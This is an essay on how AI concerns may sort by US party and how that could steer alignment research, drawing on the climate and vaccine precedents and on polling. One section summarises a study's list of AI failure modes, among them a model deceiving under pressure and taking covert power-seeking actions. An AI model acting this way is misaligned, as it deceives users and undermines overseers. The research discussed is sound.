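# Partisan sorting of AI harms and its effect on alignment research priorities

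## What partisan sorting is and how it could reach research

Partisan sorting is the process by which people's views on an issue come to line up with the party they support. In the United States, it has happened with abortion, climate change and vaccines. Artificial intelligence is a newer issue, and people worry about it for different reasons: an AI system may treat some groups unfairly, spread falsehoods, take people's jobs or, in the most extreme case, escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Governments, companies and charities fund research on all of these. If one of these worries became associated with Democrats or Republicans, research on it could start to depend on which party holds power.

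### Sorting, polarization and the party gap

Polarization, strictly speaking, means that opinion moves toward opposite extremes, though people often use the word for any disagreement between the parties. It can happen without sorting. If everyone with a mild view on gun control adopted an extreme one, in both parties alike, the country would polarize but the parties would look no more different than before. The political scientist Morris Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, illustrates the difference with an invented electorate of 300 people. The last column below adds the party gap, which here is the percentage of Democrats who are liberal minus the percentage of Republicans who are.

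| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives | 40 points |
| Polarization only | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives | 40 points |
| Sorting only | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives | 100 points |
| Both | 150 liberals | none | 150 conservatives | 100 points |

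The gap stays at 40 when moderate views disappear and rises to 100 when the parties sort, so it measures sorting well but does not detect polarization.

Write D(t) for the share of Democrats who hold a view at time t and R(t) for the share of Republicans. The gap is G(t) = D(t) − R(t), which is negative when Republicans are the more worried party. Sorting is a lasting change in G on an identically worded question, though a lasting move toward zero reverses earlier sorting. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans call some risk serious, a gap of 10 points. If the figures later settle at 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 points and the issue has sorted. If they settle at 80% and 70%, concern has risen by 20 points in both parties, but the issue has not sorted. The change has to last because polls are noisy. With 500 supporters of each party in each of two polls, chance alone can shift the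 gap by up to about nine points.

Another weakness of the measure, which Downey points out in *Polarization and partisan sorting*, is that each party's membership changes over time. A worried Republican who leaves the party widens the gap without changing their mind. Fiorina lists the ways sorting can happen: people may adopt their party's view, keep their view and switch parties, or die and be replaced by younger voters whose opinions fit together better. Most of the evidence he reviews suggests that people change their views more often than their party, though one study of views on abortion found the reverse.

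Abortion also shows how slow partisan sorting can be. Since 1972, the General Social Survey, an American poll, has asked about the same six circumstances in which a woman might want an abortion. For four decades, the average American has approved of abortion in about four of them. Delegates to the party conventions had begun to diverge on abortion before the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling in *Roe v. Wade*, but Democratic and Republican voters began to diverge only after 1992. Fiorina considers it typical that the political class sorts first, the attentive public follows, and ordinary party supporters never fully catch up.

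### Cues, salience and ownership

Voters learn where their side stands from elite cues, which are signals from a party leader, commentator or allied group. For example, a senator might tell supporters that fear of AI is a fad of the other party. Levendusky argues in *The Partisan Sort* that sorting among voters results directly from leaders defining their parties in increasingly polarized terms.

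The effect of a cue depends on the issue. Researchers writing for LSE (2019) found that cues moved people less when a policy's ideological meaning was plain than when it was ambiguous. Democrats would favor either sales or income taxes, depending on which their party backed, until they learned that sales taxes fall harder on the poor. AI policy is unfamiliar and technical, so cues ought to have a large effect on opinions about it. But in two experiments reported in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, Bullock (2011) found that facts about a policy swayed people at least as much as cues did, though he cautions that people rarely have such facts. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, which reports experiments on oil drilling and immigration, concludes that cues grow stronger when the parties' leaders are far apart. An experimenter has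 to vary both the message and the messenger at random to separate their effects. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed such an experiment on racial bias, automation of jobs and the social effects of language models.

Salience is how much weight people give an issue when they vote or act. A voter can believe that AI is dangerous and still choose a candidate on the price of groceries. AI seems to be in roughly this position. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found widespread pessimism about AI among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, yet AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue there. Even when an issue has low salience, small groups who care intensely about it can block policies that most people like. Good Authority (2024),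 a site where political scientists explain their field, calls these groups "issue publics". Few voters will ever hear of a decision about research funding, so it looks like an easy target for such a group.

Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Republicans have traditionally emphasized national security and Democrats social welfare, each hoping voters would have its issue in mind on election day. According to *The conceptualisation and measurement of issue ownership (2015)*, a party may also own an issue because the public thinks it pays the issue more attention. A new technology has no owner at first, but some of the problems people associate with it, such as racial discrimination, already do.

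### Alignment research and failure modes

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue intended goals and on detecting when they do not. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient (2026)* traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that we should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The research consists of training systems to behave well, evaluating existing systems, and revising what people require of them.

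A failure mode is a specific way in which an AI system can go wrong, such as flattering a user who is mistaken. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten. They include deception, which the paper defines as stating something the model privately knows to be false when pressured; power seeking, or taking covert or harmful actions to gain an unneeded advantage; and social bias, where a person's demographic group drives what the model writes. An engineer can list these in one table, each with its own tests, but a politician would sort them very differently. Social bias sounds like civil rights law, power seeking sounds like science fiction or national security, and "concealing uncertainty", another of the ten, does not sound political.

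### How a new issue acquires a party

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, propose an account of how this happens and test it on AI. In their account, a new issue has no settled coalitions, no agreed definition of the problem and no committee or agency to which it obviously belongs, so legislators have no established party line to consult. Four things then fill these gaps, and each can trigger or avoid a partisan reaction.

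How partisan an AI bill becomes depends partly on how the problem is defined. The complaint that nobody can see inside an algorithm has little party history, whereas the complaint that it discriminates by race brings AI into one of the oldest arguments in American politics. The choice of policy tool also matters. A duty to notify job applicants provokes less conflict than a duty to file reports with the state, because the reporting duty revives the dispute over the size of government. The stakeholders who testify have an effect too. Academics can reassure both parties, while civil rights groups and technology executives are more likely to prompt an opposing side to appear. Finally, the bill tends to inherit the regular participants and degree of partisanship of the policy area it falls under, such as policing or insurance.

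Political scientists call such an area a subsystem. Since AI fits into many subsystems, a bill's sponsor can pick the one whose politics most favor the bill, a tactic that Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". (The better-known "venue shopping" means choosing between institutions, such as a court and a legislature.) Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, similarly expects that AI will activate existing political divides and probably not create new ones.

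To test the framework, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. They heard from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. They also reviewed the votes, hearings and testimony for four cases of AI regulation that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

Legislators in the two parties agreed on general questions about AI. About 65% wanted to start regulating it immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed about how to regulate it. Formal government regulation had the support of 67% of Democrats, compared with 38% of Republicans. They also disagreed about particular uses of AI. The table gives the share of each party who thought the risks of each use outweighed the benefits.

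| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | +36 |
| Policing | 51% | 18% | +33 |
| Automating labor | 30% | 18% | +12 |
| Recommending products and news | 53% | 48% | +5 |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | −3 |

These percentages come from only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even with samples that small, the gaps on weapons and policing are too wide to attribute to chance, but the gap on labor could be due to chance.

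The cases show how the triggers affected real bills. In Idaho in 2019, Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill on the algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial. The first version required proof that the tools were free of bias. Opponents denied that the tools were biased, and the bill only narrowly passed committee. Chaney then dropped the requirement but kept a right of public inspection, and the bill passed unanimously. The bail industry helped draft the bill because the algorithms threatened its business, so the case doesn't fit the usual picture of industry opposing regulation.

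In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. But two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some of these employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired.

Colorado offers the sharpest contrast. Its 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups. No academic testified, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools, and only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans voted for it, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Jacobson and colleagues credit the academics, divisions among the technology's users, and the bill's pairing of policing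 with education. One bill of each kind is too few to tell which of these factors mattered.

The triggers are plausible, and the Idaho episode is hard to explain without something like them. But the questionnaire was sent out only once, so it measures the partisan gap at a single moment and cannot show sorting, which is a change over time. Illinois allows a comparison over time, but the proposal changed as well as the votes. All the bills became law, so any that failed because of partisanship are missing. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part. The evidence also stops in 2022. The questionnaire didn't ask about AI escaping human control or causing extinction, so there are no data to test the framework's prediction about catastrophic risk.

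### Four routes from politics to research

State insurance law has little direct connection to alignment research, but politics could influence research through public grants, the official mandates of government institutes, companies' choices about what to test and publicise, and researchers' own choice of topic. Grants and mandates could have this effect even if voters have not sorted by party, as long as party leaders have taken sides and control the relevant agency.

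A rival explanation for all four is that the technology itself changed. Once AI systems began to carry out long tasks on their own, researchers had good reason to study how such systems deceive or disobey, regardless of who was in office. A fall in papers on discrimination alongside a rise in papers on deception is therefore weak evidence that partisan sorting changed research priorities. Better evidence would come from comparing a failure mode that sorted with a similar one that did not, or the United States with a country whose parties have not divided on the issue.

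Public grants are the most direct route, because a legislature or an appointed official can stop paying for a topic. Good evidence of this would be cancellations that follow a change of party control and hit one topic harder than neighbouring projects of similar cost and quality. The same teams should then publish fewer papers, probably after a year or more. A cut to an agency's whole budget would show only that science had less money. Keyword counts can mislead, so somebody has to read the methods as well as the abstracts. Chaney, for example, dropped the word "bias" but kept much of the substance.

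Several governments now run institutes that test AI systems, and each institute's mandate sets what it should look for. To show that partisan sorting reaches research this way, one would compare an institute's mandate before and after a change of government, then check whether its staff, budget and published tests changed too. The renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 is weak evidence on its own, and a change in its tests would be stronger. Lists of research priorities from abroad provide a useful baseline. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)*, which Singapore's AI safety institute hosts, has separate headings for loss-of-control risk and for the downstream impact of AI systems. If an American institute dropped a subject that lists like this one kept, a change in the science would probably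 not be the reason.

Partisan sorting could reach research through companies, because the people who build AI models also do much of the research on how those models fail. Two of the three researchers who wrote the study of automated researchers work at or with the developer Anthropic, and Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, include one person who works at OpenAI. A firm that hopes for government contracts, or fears regulation, has a reason to talk about the failures that do not annoy the party in power. If a company reported a test in the safety documents for one model and left it out for the next, soon after political pressure and for no technical reason, that would be evidence of this effect. The company may still have kept running the test in private, but internal records or staff testimony could settle whether it stopped the research or only stopped publicizing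 it.

Researchers' own choices are the hardest to observe, since a project that nobody proposed leaves no record. Researchers might avoid a topic for fear of losing a grant or a job, but they might equally be drawn to a topic because it has been attacked. One could survey them anonymously about what they have dropped and why, and compare those who depend on American public money with those who do not. Habit probably slows any such shift. *Alignment Forecasting*, for instance, takes its 16 failure modes from earlier alignment work, so a list can stay in use after the politics of the year it was written have changed.

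Automation may make this choice matter more. In the study of automated researchers, Chen and colleagues had AI agents work on reducing alignment failures at about $4 an hour each, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human experts. On all seven failures for which the experts had offered ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, although the humans had no chance to revise theirs. Under the study's proposed division of labour, people would choose or build the benchmarks, the standard tests used to score each failure. Agents would do little work on a failure mode without a benchmark, so any partisan influence on what people decide to measure would have a large effect on which failures the agents work to reduce.

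## How climate change and vaccines became partisan

In 2001, most Republicans and most Democrats agreed that people were warming the planet. As recently as 2019, large majorities in both parties wanted public schools to require childhood vaccines. The parties have since divided on both issues. Pollsters asked about both before and after the split, and several groups of researchers have tried to explain it, so these cases are a reasonable guide to what partisan sorting on AI would look like.

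### The party gap on climate change

Since 2001, Gallup has asked Americans whether rising temperatures are due more to pollution from human activities or to natural changes. That year, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed human activities. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that by March 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, so the party gap had grown from 20 points to 62. The question has no middle answer, so someone who thinks both causes matter has to pick the larger one (full wording in NCSE's *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup*, 2026).

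Answers to another Gallup question, whether the effects of global warming have already begun, show when the parties' views shifted. The figures up to 2010 come from *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011), and the 2026 figures come from Gallup. The gaps are calculated before rounding.

| March | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
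|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | +11 |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | +15 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | +33 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | +41 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | +54 |

Between 2004 and 2008, the partisan gap more than doubled because Democrats became more convinced. Belief among Republicans then fell by 13 points in two years and is now about where it was in 2010.

McCright and Dunlap pooled the ten polls from 2001 to 2010 because each covered only about 1,000 people. They then tested whether party became a better predictor of people's answers over time, after controlling for age, sex, race, income, education, churchgoing and sympathy with the environmental movement. It did on all four questions they examined, which covered belief, worry and personal threat. They call this stronger link between party and opinion "polarization", but it is a measure of sorting.

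The gap on policy is about as wide. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 adults in March 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more federal action on climate change. In a decade of asking about this, Pew has never found a gap below 51 points, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

A few years ago, there was some reason to think the partisan divide on climate might narrow. The Survey Center on American Life's *Toward a Climate Change Consensus?* (2019) reported that only 59% of Republicans had agreed with their party on climate in 2016, compared with about 80% on immigration, guns and health care. Majorities of both parties also liked solar and wind power. But Republicans who disagreed with their party on climate did not necessarily care much about the issue, and the share of Republicans who worry a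 great deal about global warming has since dropped to 6%, the lowest Gallup has recorded.

### Organised opposition

Political leaders began to divide on climate about a decade before voters did. According to McCright and Dunlap, conservative foundations and think tanks started organising against environmental treaties around the time of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, their leaders gave a platform to the few scientists who rejected the mainstream view.

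The parties were not yet completely divided on climate change. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or bind the United States without also binding developing countries. In 2000, George W. Bush promised during his presidential campaign to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. He dropped the pledge less than two months after taking office (Center for Public Integrity, *The Politics of Energy*). If he had kept it, Republican voters would have heard a very different message from their president.

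McCright and Dunlap (2003), in *Defeating Kyoto*, argue that the conservative movement was a major reason the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to cut emissions. They studied 14 think tanks, including the American Enterprise Institute, that published 224 documents on global warming between 1990 and 1997. In these documents, the think tanks argued that the evidence was weak, that warming would do good if it happened, and that the proposed policies would do more harm than warming.

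The researchers also reviewed the 37 congressional hearings held mainly on global warming in those years. Think-tank fellows testified three times in the five years up to 1994, and six times in the three years after Republicans took control of Congress. Four of the five most prominent American climate sceptics held a fellowship at one of these think tanks or a similar one.

This is good evidence that a Republican Congress gave the think tanks better access, although nine of 287 testimonies is not many. It is weaker evidence about voters. McCright and Dunlap themselves cite a 1998 poll, taken after the campaign had been running for most of a decade, in which an overwhelming majority of Americans considered global warming a real problem that required action.

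The amount spent opposing climate action is also easy to overstate. The sociologist Robert Brulle put the total income of the groups opposing it at an average of just over $900 million a year, but Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* notes that much of that money went to other causes. The think tanks probably influenced voters mainly by supplying arguments to politicians and commentators whom Republicans already trusted.

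### Backlash against Democrats

Republicans may instead have been reacting to the other party. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues that when prominent Democrats spoke up about climate change, Republicans took it as a sign that the issue belonged to their opponents and became more sceptical. On this account, repeatedly hearing Democrats affirm the science would be enough to make Republican voters doubt it, even if they never heard a Republican deny it.

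To test the idea, Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism from 2001 to 2014, with a longer annual series going back to 1986. They used software to count each party's messages in news coverage and compared the counts with the scepticism measure. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with cues from party leaders, and more strongly with Democratic cues. Because Democrats might talk more about climate when the argument is already heated, the researchers also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants weren't a representative sample, but random assignment can show whether the cues had a causal effect on them.

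Gallup's yearly figures only partly support the theory that Democratic messengers put Republicans off. Belief in warming among Republicans did not drop soon after Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, released his climate film in 2006. In March 2007, 46% of Republicans thought warming had begun, compared with 45% a year earlier. Their belief fell steeply between March 2008 and March 2009, as Barack Obama won the presidency. Perhaps a Democrat who can pass laws provokes more of a backlash than one out of office. But the financial crisis happened at the same time, and belief among Democrats also dropped, by about eight points.

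Many conservatives doubt both climate change and evolution, but *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change and made no difference to their doubts about evolution. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) likewise concluded from Gallup polls taken in 1990, 2000 and 2010 that people seem to sort by party only once they have learned something about an issue and where leaders stand on it. The party gap on climate change therefore seems to depend on elite cues, although a gap can exist without them, as it does on evolution.

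### Identity-protective reasoning

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks well-informed people have a good reason to take a politician's word over a scientist's. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, so being wrong about it does them no harm, but disagreeing with everyone they know can lose them friends. Kahan gives the example of an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming and finds that his colleagues start to avoid him. People in such a position will use whatever reasoning ability they have to reach the conclusion their group holds, which psychologists call identity-protective reasoning.

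*The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested this against the simpler theory that people disagree because they don't understand the science. In the study, 1,540 American adults rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, took a science quiz and worked through some math problems. If ignorance caused the disagreement, the people with the best scores should have disagreed least.

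People with the highest test scores disagreed most about the risk of climate change. The study grouped people by their values instead of their party. "Hierarchical individualists", who accept social ranks and dislike interference in private decisions, rated the risk at 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and more collective action, rated it at 7.4. As test scores rose, concern fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (a correlation of −0.12) and rose slightly among egalitarian communitarians (0.08).

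The difference between the groups is very large, but it widens only slightly as knowledge increases. A correlation of −0.12 means test scores account for about 1.4% of the variation in concern among hierarchical individualists. This is evidence against the theory that education would end the disagreement, but it is too weak to show that clever people are especially prone to self-deception. The study also measured opinion at only one point in time, so it cannot show why the gap grew when it did.

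McCright and Dunlap found a similar pattern, with a wider gap between the parties among college graduates. Among people without a degree, 59% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans thought global warming had begun. Among graduates, the figures were 79% and 45%. Identity-protective reasoning would produce this wider gap, but graduates also follow more political news and so hear more cues from their own side, which would have the same effect.

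The three explanations are compatible. Think tanks can supply the arguments, Democratic politicians can make the issue look like theirs, and voters on both sides can have social reasons to go along. But the explanations imply different remedies. If organised opposition is the main cause, the remedy is to expose or outspend it. If backlash is the main cause, Democrats who campaign on the issue may make Republican opinion worse, and would do better to let someone else speak. Kahan and colleagues recommend messengers from varied backgrounds and policies that do not threaten either group's values. The timing suggests that elite cues of some kind were the trigger, since Americans' beliefs about climate changed much faster than their values.

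### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted disease

Vaccines are a better test than climate policy of whether an issue's content determines its politics. Climate policy threatens a large industry and requires people to accept more regulation, so its partisanship could seem inevitable. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) compares the similar cases of the hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines. Both viruses spread through sex and can cause cancer, hepatitis B of the liver and HPV of the cervix. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended each vaccine for all young people, and each raised the question of whether schools should require it.

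States across the country added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements with little controversy. Legislatures had usually delegated the decision to public health boards. Interest groups had little influence over these boards, so they had little reason to start a public dispute. Parents heard about the vaccine from their pediatricians, and more than 90% of 13- and 14-year-old boys and girls had received it by the time the HPV dispute broke out.

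The HPV vaccine Gardasil took a different route, largely because of its manufacturer, Merck. The company asked the Food and Drug Administration for fast-track approval, which required evidence of an unusually serious threat. Cervical cancer met that requirement, so in 2006 the agency approved the vaccine for females only. The CDC then recommended it for girls of 11 and 12, before most became sexually active. Newspapers and magazines soon asked whether it would encourage promiscuity.

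Merck also ran a campaign to get state legislatures to require the vaccine. It paid for lobbying by Women in Government, a group that conservatives knew for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. The company also gave money to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas and a favourite of religious conservatives, and Perry ordered schools to require the shot. When reporters discovered the payments, the Texas legislature overturned the order before anyone had received a dose under it. Dozens of states considered a mandate, and all of them rejected it except Virginia, where Merck had agreed to open a factory.

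Merck may have hurried because GlaxoSmithKline was developing a competing vaccine. Kahan and Landrum think a slower approach would have avoided most of the trouble. Regulators approved Gardasil for boys three years later anyway, and religious conservative groups had promised not to oppose the vaccine as long as no legislature made it compulsory. In 2015, Rhode Island added it to the list of vaccines required for school through the ordinary administrative process.

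Experiments support part of this account. When Kahan's team gave people balanced, accurate information about the HPV vaccine, those with opposing values moved further apart. But people on both sides also gave great weight to public health experts, and they tended to agree when they had the same impression of what the experts thought. Kahan reports in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that people divided more when something suggested that the vaccine was a matter of group conflict. Either a news report or the way the fictional experts arguing for and against the vaccine looked could suggest this.

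Two vaccines are a small sample, and they differed in more than their marketing. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to child, so doctors can recommend the vaccine without talking about sex. Kahan and Landrum's groups also differ by cultural values, which overlap with party but are not the same. Still, the comparison suggests that a vaccine against a sexually transmitted disease need not cause a political fight, and that how it is introduced matters a good deal.

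### COVID-19 and the spread to childhood vaccines

Before the pandemic, routine childhood vaccines were not a partisan issue. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, rejected the idea that resistance to them was growing. It also found that this idea could do harm, because people who read a message blaming opposition to vaccines on hostility to science began to divide over vaccines along the same lines as they did on climate change and marijuana.

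The COVID-19 vaccines were more likely than most to appeal to both parties, because Donald Trump's first administration paid for much of their development through Operation Warp Speed and Joe Biden's administration distributed them. Yet by September 2021, 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had received at least one dose, according to surveys by the health research organisation KFF. Biden announced a vaccination rule for large employers that same month, which may have hardened opposition but came too late to have created the gap.

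Views of childhood vaccines then began to follow the same pattern. In 2019, about eight in ten Republicans told Pew that public schools should require healthy children to have the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, less than 10 points below the share of Democrats. By late 2025, Republican support had fallen to about half while Democratic support had barely changed, widening the gap to more than 30 points. Much of the fall had happened by 2023, so Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine critic who became health secretary in 2025, cannot have caused all of it.

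Republicans may object more to vaccine mandates than to the vaccines. More than nine in ten American kindergartners still had their measles shots in the 2024–25 school year, which would be impossible if half of Republican parents were refusing them. But the change in their views shows that partisan sorting can spread from a new product to an old one that had decades of support from both parties.

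### What happened to the research

Critics of climate science attacked its funding long before voters sorted by party on the issue. In a speech outside the Capitol in October 1997, David Ridenour of the National Center for Public Policy Research, one of the 14 think tanks, claimed that some scientists would do anything to keep their federal grants. But Congress kept funding climate research, even after the party gap among voters became enormous.

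For example, the Trump administration's proposed budget for fiscal year 2026 would have closed the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and cut NASA's spending on Earth science by about half. In January 2026, a Republican-controlled Congress rejected most of both cuts. These programmes have support outside climate politics because farmers, airlines and coastal towns all want good forecasts.

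Work that the administration could stop on its own authority fared worse. In April 2025, it dismissed the roughly 400 experts who were writing the next National Climate Assessment, a report that federal law requires. That December, it announced a plan to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. An AI programme's legal footing may likewise protect it better than public opinion does. A grant or testing institute that an agency head can end by letter is much more exposed than a programme with its own line in a spending bill.

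Vaccine research suffered more directly. In March 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began cancelling or cutting back dozens of grants for studying why people hesitate to get vaccinated and how to change their minds, saying the topic was no longer a priority. The National Science Foundation terminated grants on misinformation shortly afterward. In August, the health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth almost $500 million. The most widely used COVID-19 shots in the United States are mRNA vaccines.

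In both cases officials targeted a particular topic. Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, a claim most vaccine scientists reject, while his department put new money into vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses. The department also said that other uses of mRNA were unaffected, so the cuts affected the application that had become controversial but not the underlying technology.

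Party control cannot be the whole explanation, because the same president's first administration had paid for the mRNA vaccines. Between his two terms, Republican voters' opinion of vaccines changed, and so did the person running the health department. The effects of these two changes are hard to separate, though a president would have been less likely to appoint Kennedy while Republicans still supported vaccines as strongly as Democrats did.

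Attitudes to science in general have shifted too. In a Pew survey that Smith reported for the *Los Angeles Times* in January 2026, 65% of Democrats said the United States was losing ground to other countries in scientific achievement, up 28 points since 2023. Among Republicans, the figure fell 12 points to 32%. In 2023, Republicans had been the more pessimistic party. The obvious explanation is that the White House had changed hands, since American science did not change enough in that time to justify the two parties' opposite shifts.

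### Whether researchers changed their words or their topics

In 2017, the first year of Trump's first term, NPR found that about 40% fewer National Science Foundation grants mentioned "climate change" in their public summaries than the year before. Some researchers said they had removed the phrase but kept the project, so the drop overstates how much the research itself changed.

The best evidence that researchers also abandon topics comes from another field. In 2003, members of Congress questioned several NIH grants for research on sexual behavior, and a conservative group circulated a much longer list of scientists whose work it disliked. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed 82 researchers whose work had been attacked. About half said they now removed controversial words from their grant applications, and about a quarter had dropped entire topics, even though NIH ended up defending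 the grants. Colleagues who only read about the dispute in the news probably changed less.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The clearest difference is the position of the industry. Oil and coal companies helped pay for the campaign to discredit climate science, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A Republican who distrusts environmentalists and academics might still listen to a chief executive. But the companies sell the product they are warning about, so a sceptic can dismiss the warnings as advertising, or as an excuse for rules that would burden smaller competitors. And if the public comes to see a company as friendly to one party, people could start to accept or reject its warnings along party lines.

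AI also lacks the kind of scientific consensus that exists on climate change, where a party's supporters can be measurably out of line with the evidence. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so a gap between the parties on that question would not show which side was misreading the science. Either party could also more easily find respectable experts who agreed with it.

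People have more direct experience of AI than of the climate or of rare diseases. Someone who uses a chatbot every day, or who has lost work to one, can form an opinion of it without hearing from a politician. This experience ought to weaken the influence of party cues on opinions about jobs and everyday errors. It should do little to weaken their influence on opinions about loss of human control, which voters know about only from other people.

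Climate science relies heavily on government satellites, ships and computers, while private companies pay for much of the research on advanced AI. Some of that AI research would therefore continue even if the federal government cancelled every grant on an AI topic. The companies' dependence on government contracts and goodwill would then matter more than the grants.

Finally, climate change is one issue with one main remedy, burning less fossil fuel, whereas AI raises several issues with different remedies, some of which appeal to Republicans. Chip export controls, for instance, fit the party's traditional emphasis on national security. Discrimination by AI could become a partisan issue while catastrophic risk stays bipartisan, or the reverse, so each concern needs to be tested separately for partisan sorting.

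### A checklist for the AI cases

The conditions below preceded partisan sorting on climate change, the HPV vaccine or the COVID-19 vaccines. They overlap with the four triggers Jacobson and colleagues proposed for AI bills, but they also cover what happens outside legislatures. None is sufficient alone. For example, conservatives objected to making the HPV vaccine compulsory, but the hepatitis B vaccine became compulsory for schoolchildren without a fight.

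| Question to ask about an AI concern | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Have party leaders taken opposite positions in public? | Republican leaders in Congress challenged climate science after 1994 |
| Do its best-known advocates belong to one side? | Al Gore on climate; Women in Government on HPV |
| Does the proposed remedy offend one side's existing values? | Emission limits; compulsory vaccination |
| Has the decision moved from experts or agencies to elected politicians? | State legislatures took up HPV mandates that health boards would normally have handled |
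| Does an organised group gain by pressing the issue? | Fossil fuel companies; Merck |
| Does news coverage present it as a fight between familiar groups? | Stories about the "promiscuity" vaccine |
| Has a related issue already sorted? | COVID-19 vaccines, before childhood vaccines |

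## General concern about AI among Republicans and Democrats, 2021 to 2026

When the Pew Research Center first asked Americans how they felt about AI in daily life, in 2021, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. In 2026, Democrats are more worried on almost every general question pollsters have asked. The size of the gap is less clear. Estimates range from 1 to 24 percentage points, and most come from questions asked only once.

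### The end of the Republican lead

Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to choose "more concerned", according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that this gap had disappeared by June 2025.

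| More concerned than excited | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | mid-40s | about −15 |
| July–August 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |

Up to 2023, concern rose by similar amounts in both parties, so the gap barely changed. Over the next two years, concern fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats. The national figure only went from 52% to 50% in that time, so it didn't show the partisan shift. Pew surveyed about 5,000 people in 2025, so the 14-point change in the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

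The 2021 question began with a sentence explaining what AI programs do, which Pew later dropped. The change probably made little difference, because the national figure was 37% with the old wording and 38% with the new wording in December 2022. The figure rose sharply between that December, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and the following summer, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since (Pew Research Center, 2026).

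Pew repeated the question in June 2026 with 3,488 adults, and 52% were more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55%, but it does not break the answers down by party. The party split can't be inferred from the overall 52%, which is compatible with equal concern in both parties and also with concern being 20 points higher among Democrats.

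Pew did publish party figures for other questions in the same survey. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries (60% to 45%). These answers show that the parties disagreed about some of the aims and effects of AI by mid-2026, but they don't show how general concern had changed in either party.

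### The polls of 2026

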